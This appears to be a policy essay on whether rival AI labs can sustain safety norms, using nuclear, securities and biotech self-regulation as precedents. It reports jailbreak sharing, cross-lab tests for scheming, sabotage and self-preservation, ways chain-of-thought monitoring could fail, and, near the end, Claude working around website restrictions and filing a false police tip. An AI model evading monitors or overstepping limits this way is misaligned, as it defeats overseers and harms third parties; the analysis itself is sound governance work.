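American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how INPO changed the industry. Officials recalled that before the accident each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the companies saw that a badly run plant anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them, which is what the book's title refers to.

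The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. It reported that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, usually with a team of about twenty. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies for that inspection only. They spent two weeks on site and several more preparing, writing and reviewing their report. Visiting inspectors also learned things they could use at their own plants.

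INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Other executives might then lend that company some of their experts. INPO named only the best plants at the dinner for all the conference guests and did not publish the grades.

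The companies' mutual insurer also reviewed the grades each year and charged well-rated sites less. No company had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and would have risked losing its cover. INPO also told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), when it found serious problems at a plant.

The nuclear power companies in INPO mostly did not compete with one another. Each typically sold electricity in its own territory at prices that state officials approved, so it did not lose customers by sending an expert to help another company's plant. INPO continued after some states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, but by then it had nearly two decades of authority and an insurer's backing. AI labs would have to show their weaknesses to direct competitors from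 the start.

The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly. INPO's president, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, said that the average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and that workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its former level. These are INPO's own figures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

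### Brokers who cannot resign

A brokerage that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot leave and carry on trading. Federal law requires firms that sell securities to the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, so a firm that is expelled must close, as the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA* (2017) explains. FINRA can also bar individual brokers from the industry and fine firms, and its fines totaled $94 million in 2015. A firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and then to the courts.

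Members do not control FINRA the way power companies control INPO. According to FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024), most of its governors come from outside the industry and are not allowed to have a material business relationship with a broker. The rest are its chief executive and representatives of firms of different sizes. The SEC also examines FINRA regularly.

Brokers compete intensely for customers under FINRA's common rules, so competition does not make such rules impossible. But FINRA is poor evidence for conduct norms, because the law requires firms to join. The Heritage Foundation, which thinks FINRA needs more oversight from Congress and the SEC, says FINRA is neither a true self-regulatory organisation nor a government agency. It also blames FINRA's rules for part of the decline in the number of small brokerages. The labs planning SAFA have taken FINRA as a model, but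 unless a similar law requires membership, SAFA would lack FINRA's main source of power.

In 2004 the SEC also set up a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The banks, including Bear Stearns, badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to their mortgage investments. In 2008 the SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

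### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria.

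Nobody had the authority to enforce the request, and nobody inspected laboratories for compliance. Berg later said that scientists everywhere had followed it. No well-known breach contradicts this, but a secret experiment might have gone undetected.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether and how to end the pause. They disagreed about the danger. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, now wanted it to end. The participants agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

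This is the closest of the four cases to AI labs delaying their own work, but it lasted only about seven months and covered a small part of biology. The scientists competed for discoveries and prizes, but because everyone observed the pause, none of them fell behind their rivals. They also had few investors or customers to answer to, as commercial use was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech, the first major company to use it, opened in 1976.

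In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines. Institutions had to follow them and set up committees to review experiments, or lose NIH funding for this research. Private companies could comply voluntarily, but they had no NIH grants to lose.

Competition tested the guidelines almost immediately. In early 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The group later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but most outsiders learned of the breach only months afterwards, from a news report in the journal Science. A few years later NIH used its power against Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, who lost federal research money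 for treating two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval.

### Did regulation do the work?

Government power backed INPO, FINRA and the NIH guidelines. Perhaps their results came mostly from regulators, and the norms that industries and scientists made for themselves added little.

Having a government regulator is not enough to make an industry's own norms effective, as the chemical industry shows. Members and non-members of Responsible Care, the industry's code, faced the same federal environmental laws and had to report toxic releases to the same agency, yet members did no better on pollution. The government did not enforce the code, and the industry association did not expel companies that ignored it. INPO's findings, by contrast, could reach both the insurer and the NRC.

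INPO's contribution is difficult to measure because all the nuclear companies joined, leaving no outsiders for comparison. The NRC was also considering stricter rules in the early 1980s, according to the National Academies, so the companies had a reason to improve before it imposed them. They had a commercial reason too, since a plant that seldom shuts down sells more electricity. A typical reactor's output rose from about 63 per cent of the maximum in the 1980s to 91 per cent by 2010.

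The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania helps separate INPO's role from that of the regulator, the NRC. In December 1984, INPO told the plant owner's chief executive that performance was declining, and raised concerns about supervision and accountability. It followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. In March 1987, the NRC confirmed that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. It told Congress that this had been going on for some time and that shift supervisors knew about it, and it ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, a panel INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

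INPO identified the decline more than two years before the shutdown, so the company's peers contributed something that regulation alone had not. But their disapproval did not get the plant fixed in that time. It had much more influence after the NRC closed the plant and the owner needed approval to reopen it.

A critic of the NRC unintentionally provides some evidence that INPO mattered. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If the NRC was that lenient, its rules are less likely to explain all of the industry's improvement. The Project, a campaign group, concluded instead that the leniency left serious safety problems unresolved.

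Electric companies have also tried self-regulation with less government involvement. When political opposition blocked rules on the toxic ash left by coal-fired power stations, the companies relied on a voluntary plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons. The oil spill commission treats this as a warning about self-policing without oversight. The case also weakens the idea that INPO succeeded simply because power companies did not compete, since many of the companies with coal ash had little competition either.

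The 1974 moratorium is the clearest exception to the theory that regulation made these norms work, because scientists stopped before any rule required it. But they gave up much less than a lab would by delaying its main product, and for a much shorter time. Among business rivals, brokers and chemical distributors had the strictest schemes, under which an offender could lose its licence or its suppliers. None of these cases shows competitors keeping an expensive norm for years when a member could leave and go on selling as before.

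## What safety work have rival AI labs shared?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023 to develop safety practices and share information. A lab that left the Forum could still sell its models and would mainly lose the information other members share with it. Outside the Forum, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, researchers from several labs have argued for a common scientific position, and two labs jointly announced a dangerous discovery in December 2026.

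### Reporting flaws to rivals

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum asked it to set up secure channels for sharing safety information, but its members did not sign an information-sharing agreement until 28 March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before the agreement, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

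Sharing under the agreement is voluntary and covers three categories. Members can report vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. They can report threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and who might be behind those attempts. They can also report "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Reporting capabilities could disadvantage a lab the most, because rivals would learn how good its model has become.

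In May 2026 the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese lab was a member, and neither were xAI, Cohere, Nvidia, Naver or Magic, all of which have published safety frameworks. Two months later xAI's Elon Musk suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. The Forum already offered its members something similar.

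Little is public about what members have shared. In its February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum wrote that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had used some of this material to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions that both legitimate researchers and attackers might ask. The Forum did not say how many reports members had made or which companies had made them, and it described no flaw that a member had fixed as a result. In its May issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without an example.

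Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. A yearly count of reports would reveal much less. INPO also kept its grades from the public, but its inspectors looked for problems themselves, whereas Forum members decide what to report.

A lab could therefore keep quiet about a flaw with little risk of discovery. In the repeated game between two labs, *L*, the time before a rival notices a breach, then has no limit, so *d^L* shrinks to zero and the threat of retaliation no longer deters a breach. Labs will keep sharing only if they gain at least as much from it as from silence, or if their staff think it is right. A lab could avoid notice by holding back only its most valuable discoveries, though it would eventually stand out if it never reported anything.

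The agreement also limits what members may do with a rival's information. The issue brief lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, designing safety tests and preparing for incidents. These limits make reporting safer for a lab, although outsiders can't tell whether an engineer who reads about a competitor's weakness uses the knowledge only for safety.

The Forum says in the brief that sharing is "heavily trust-dependent" and quickly loses its value if members fear regulators, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Competition law also limits what rivals can tell each other. Partly for these reasons, the Forum separates voluntary sharing from the formal reports that companies must make to governments after a serious incident. In slides for a May workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it said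 that it plays no part in mandatory reporting. It argues that companies would tell their rivals less if telling them about a near miss created a legal duty to report it. That is plausible, but the separation also means that no regulator compares what a lab tells its rivals with what the lab knows.

The best-documented use of the Forum protects the labs' revenue. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect *adversarial distillation*, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one, against the owner's terms of service. American officials estimate that this costs American labs billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The three rivals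 evidently trust the Forum enough to use it on a problem that matters to them. But they share an opponent and lose money by staying silent, so we can infer little from this example about whether they would share information that helps only the public.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and described the work in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, published on 27 August (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already on sale. OpenAI used the Claude models through the public API, the connection that lets any paying customer's software use a model. Both labs relaxed some of the safeguards around their models because these would have blocked the tests.

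In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and then tried to trick the model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 when a user's requests conflicted with the instructions of the company deploying the model. This comparison probably favored the Claude models, because OpenAI's testers had developed those prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models and reused them unchanged.

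The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although mistakes by the automated grader caused some of the gap in one test. On difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less and gave more false answers. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming in tests of whether models would deceive people or secretly work against their instructions.

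Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery of users, sabotage, attempts at self-preservation and cooperation with misuse. It found no model seriously misaligned, as Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with harmful requests. Anthropic also judged o3 better aligned than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

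Each lab published results in which its rival came out ahead on something. This is encouraging, given the risk that labs will answer one harsh report with another. But the exercise did not put much strain on either lab. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, about three weeks before the reports appeared, so it could answer criticism of its older models by pointing to improvements in the new one. OpenAI also warned readers against sweeping conclusions, since each lab knew its own models better and neither had tried to make the comparison exact.

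The two companies gave up staff time and computing time, and accepted a little embarrassment. Neither let the other examine an unreleased model or gave it a say over a launch. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that this kind of collaboration was increasingly important (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*).

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a second round of testing each other's models. The Information reported on the talks in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A Chinese summary of that article, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the terms that the companies and their lawyers had discussed earlier in the year. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each lab would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and both would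 have promised not to keep any of the other's data. The talks reached the contract-drafting stage before the companies gave up "for unknown reasons", according to a news summary quoted in Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026).

Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests three obstacles to labs testing each other's models. The tester learns where a competitor's model breaks, it could train a copy on the model's answers, and its warnings leave a written record that lawyers could later use against a company that ignored them. The first two obstacles are weaker because any customer can already probe a commercial model and save its answers, and under the reported terms the labs would have promised not to save them.

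Liability is harder to dismiss as the reason the talks ended, though neither company has confirmed why they did. Musk, who also favours cross-testing, has said that the liability "would be enormous" if a lab released a model after a rival had raised an alarm. A warning about a model already on sale could also create a record that the lab had been told of a problem. If legal risk did stop the deal, it gives a lab a reason to avoid learning about its own model's faults, and goodwill between researchers would not remove that reason. Cross-testing still has supporters, including Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who called it "the smartest safety idea in months".

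### A common position on readable reasoning

Many advanced models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer a difficult question. A second AI system can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to cheat or cause harm. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) urged labs to protect this way of monitoring models while it lasts. Of the paper's 41 authors, 25 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon or Magic. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

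The method relies on a limit of the transformer, the design that nearly all leading models use. A transformer can carry out only so many reasoning steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. For a longer chain of steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Because models learn from human writing, people can usually understand this text. But a model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down, so harmless-looking text does not show that the model is safe.

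A lab could also lose the benefit of readable reasoning by accident. If it rewards a model only for correct answers, the reasoning may drift away from readable English. If it rewards reasoning for looking harmless, the model may stop writing down what it is really doing. Some experimental designs let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers rather than text. A lab that could build a better or cheaper product in one of these ways would have a commercial reason to give up readability, and would probably want to know that its rivals were not doing the same.

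Korbak and colleagues recommended that labs develop standard measures of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results alongside new models, and consider them in decisions about training and release. If the reasoning became less readable during training, for instance, a lab might go back to an earlier version of the model. But they thought a small loss of readability could be justified if the same training made a model much safer. They described the paper as their own view and not necessarily their employers'.

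The paper is a good example of employees of different companies agreeing on a practice even though their leaders disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists to warn about AI, supported it, and it had a co-author at Meta, whose chief executive opposes a joint slowdown. But most of its authors study AI safety, and they may agree with one another more than their companies do.

There is little evidence that labs now treat the recommendations as a norm of conduct, and they would first need a way to recognise a breach. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025) still described measuring monitorability efficiently as an open problem. It proposed using an ordinary language model to score whether a person could follow the written reasoning and whether that reasoning included everything needed to reach the answer. Such scores are easy to produce, and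 labs could publish them for each model, but they would still need to agree on how low a score was too low. Until they do, a lab whose new design makes reasoning less readable can truthfully say that it considered the effect on monitoring, which is most of what the original paper recommended.

### Telling the government first

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that each company published (Anthropic, 2026), they explained that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The flaws do not affect the newer American encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

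Both companies had told the United States government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that unnamed American companies had made the discoveries. The official warnings were hard to reconcile. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out that the three agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

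The labs named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack put any system in use at risk. The company seems to publish attacks that are harmless in practice and withhold the others, much as security researchers usually warn whoever can repair a flaw before telling everyone else.

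Outsiders can check very little of the December announcement. The federal warnings suggest that the American government took the discoveries seriously, but without the dates, nobody else can judge whether the labs reported the flaws as promptly as they say. The companies also did not disclose whether they had shown each other their methods, so they may have coordinated an announcement without exchanging any technical information.

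A lab gives up some scientific prestige when it holds back a major result. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and they are moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. But they did not mention delaying any models, and publishing the attack would have endangered their own systems and angered the government. Their restraint is good evidence that rivals can coordinate quickly over a serious danger, but weaker evidence of a norm between them, since each had strong reasons of its own to withhold the attack.

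### Do cheap exchanges lead to expensive ones?

On the five-rung ladder of cooperation, which runs from sharing a flaw to slowing development, all four cases are near the bottom.

| Case | Rung | What the labs gave up | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's information sharing | 1 | Staff time and the advantage of knowing about a flaw first | The terms in outline, but not who reports what |
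| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests | 2, in a mild form | Staff and computing time, some embarrassment | The results that each lab published |
| Paper on readable reasoning | None yet; 3 if labs put it in their frameworks | Researchers' time | Whether labs publish scores |
| Cryptography statement | 1 | Prestige, and the cost of extra safeguards | Very little about the discovery itself |

Some of what labs shared had commercial value, especially knowledge of a rival's weaknesses. None of the exchanges is known to have made a lab delay a product or fall behind. Labs have made bigger sacrifices when acting alone. On 30 November, for example, Anthropic postponed training its newest model by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

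Supporters of the small exchanges can reply that cooperation starts with easier commitments, and that rivals may need to share jailbreaks for years before they trust each other enough to delay a release together. Whether sharing builds that trust depends on what each lab learns from the other's behaviour.

Suppose Alder thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Birch is reliable, meaning that it would keep a promise even when doing so hurt it. If reporting a flaw requires so little sacrifice that even an unreliable Birch would always do it, a report does not change Alder's estimate. Now suppose reporting requires enough sacrifice that an unreliable Birch would do it only 60 per cent of the time, while a reliable Birch always would. One report raises Alder's estimate to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 63 per cent, and three in a row raise it to 82 per cent. Alder also has to know each time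 that Birch had something to report, and it usually cannot know this when Birch found the flaw in private. Trust therefore grows fastest from exchanges that require some sacrifice and are easy to observe, but most of the Forum's work has neither feature.

Small exchanges can also make later ones easier. The Forum now has contracts and secure channels that took its members a long time to set up. OpenAI found the 2025 tests straightforward to run and thought standard tools would make later rounds easier still. Three of the Forum's four founders are planning SAFA, the industry standards body, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Their earlier cooperation probably helped, although the summer's alarming incidents gave them a reason to act whether or not they trusted each other.

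The cross-testing talks are the clearest evidence against a steady increase in cooperation. A year after a friendly and successful pilot, the same two labs could not agree on a deal that covered only models already on sale. Testing unreleased models, as Musk has proposed, would demand much more. A lab would have to show a competitor its product before customers saw it, and might receive a written warning days before the launch.

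## Have AI labs kept safety promises that became costly?

OpenAI and Anthropic broke no promise when they gave up their talks on further cross-testing, because they hadn't signed anything. But they and most of their rivals have made public promises about safety. The first large set dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

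### The White House commitments

The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company and indicator, two of the researchers separately looked for a public document in which the company showed it had done what it promised. They ignored leaks, press reports and anything published after 2024. Their scores matched in 76 per cent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

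The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Anthropic second with 80, while Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but with eleven zeros and no full marks it cannot be higher than 21.) They averaged only 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, but all sixteen companies published what their models could do, which also helps them advertise.

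The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on keeping such commitments. But its members also build most of the leading models and attract most of the scrutiny, while some of the other companies hardly develop models at all and so have few model weights to protect.

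A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and describing defences in detail may help a thief. High scores can mislead too. Companies that make no images or audio automatically got most of the points for labelling AI-generated content. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company may also have done what it promised for reasons other than the promise.

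Labs could keep most of these promises without giving up much. None specified a test result that would oblige a lab to hold back a model, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how a lab behaves when safety conflicts with a launch.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 made a potentially much more expensive promise. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. They first had to publish a safety framework, but according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then had not done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies with no framework, including France's Mistral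 and China's Zhipu. The other two of the eight were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

Mistral's missed disclosure had little consequence. The frameworks were due in February 2025, when governments met again in Paris. That month The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, named Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that had not fully kept the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). By the end of the year, METR listed frameworks from Meta and xAI but still none from Mistral. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records that Mistral had still not published one by the following summer, although it had signed the European Union's code of practice.

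Meta has since published a more detailed framework, and rose from sixth to fourth place in the index. xAI also published a fuller framework, but fell from fourth to seventh, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Public criticism may have encouraged both companies to expand their frameworks, but American and European legal deadlines were also approaching. The complaints about Mistral came from non-profits, which had no research or technical help to withdraw. The other signatories had such help to withdraw, but there is no sign that any of them penalised Mistral.

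Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

### Grades from outside experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

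These grades do not measure compliance. The index covers 37 indicators, including how models perform on safety benchmarks and how companies work with the military, and the experts could weight them as they chose. The Future of Life Institute also had to assume that the companies' official statements were true, and it acknowledges that it can struggle to tell a secretive company from a careless one.

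The index is more useful for tracking changes in the companies' written promises. It showed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. Computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description is harsher than the wording of OpenAI's policy, which sets conditions for relaxing its safeguards.

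The reviewers also asked who inside each company could enforce a pledge. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it was unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could stop a launch without its executives' approval. A promise to hold back a model is less reassuring if the people who have to keep it are also responsible for the company's sales.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

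In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks. OpenAI said "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

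The reasoning behind the clause is that if criminals can get the same help from a competitor's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI lose it customers without protecting many people. The clause also reduces what an honest lab loses when a rival cheats, and Askell and colleagues count a smaller loss of this kind among the conditions that favour cooperation. A lab may be more willing to make a promise if it knows it won't be the only one keeping it.

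But the clause also lets one careless lab lower everyone's standards. Suppose Alder and Birch each block 95 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a third lab, Cedar, releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60 per cent. If the models' refusals are independent, an attacker who tries each model once has a 46 per cent chance of getting help from at least one. Alder and Birch could both drop to 61 per cent and still be more protective than Cedar, but the attacker's chance would rise to 78 per cent.

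An honest assessor applying OpenAI's third condition would count that as a meaningful increase in risk. But if the attacker can keep trying Cedar's model until it helps, relaxing Alder's and Birch's safeguards adds almost no risk. The answer depends on what the lab assumes about attackers, and the lab would benefit from the looser rule.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it, though OpenAI has promised to disclose publicly any use of it, which would let other labs respond. The clause is still a poor way to enforce a norm, because it doesn't penalise the careless lab. Cedar would keep the customers it had gained, at least until its rivals relaxed their own rules.

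### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's own promise to pause did not depend on what competitors did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic had to pause or delay training if a model's abilities outran the safeguards. Anthropic (2026) dropped that requirement in the third version of the policy, released on 24 February.

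Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In its new policy, the company argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

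Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this argument, because it includes a range of risk in which both firms would prefer a safe pace but neither gains by slowing down alone. However, Anthropic already had competitors when it first published the policy in 2023, and it could have made the promise conditional then. Customers, employees and officials who relied on the original wording had reason to think the company would stop regardless of what its rivals did.

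In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider labs' safety commitments worthless. Calling them worthless goes too far, because Anthropic announced the change to its policy openly and gave its reasons. Secretly ignoring the policy would have damaged trust more. Still, if a company can rewrite a promise once it becomes burdensome, rivals cannot safely base their own restraint on it.

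Anthropic replaced part of the old commitment with promises to disclose more, so outsiders will learn more about the risks it takes but have less assurance that it will stop taking them. The new policy requires regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request such reviews, according to its record of changes. Anthropic also retained a narrower promise to delay certain work if it has a significant lead.

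The change did little visible damage to Anthropic's standing. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked the company to reverse the change, but still ranked it first and gave it the same overall grade as six months earlier. Its main rivals could not credibly object, since they had weakened similar pledges. Community enforcement is unlikely to work when most of the community has relaxed the same rule.

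Anthropic gave up revenue to keep its limits on how its models are used. Between 2024 and 2026 it dropped an earlier ban on military uses, as did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but it kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model, Anthropic refused and lost the contract. However, Anthropic had set these limits itself, and they are difficult to enforce once a customer has the model. When journalists asked Amodei about an air strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

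### A disclosure before a share sale

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

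In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The delay would suggest poor monitoring if Anthropic was slow to notice the problem, and reluctance to admit what had happened if it was then slow to tell anyone.

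The law probably did not require this disclosure. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the definition covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. A false tip that nobody acted on is unlikely to qualify. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents.

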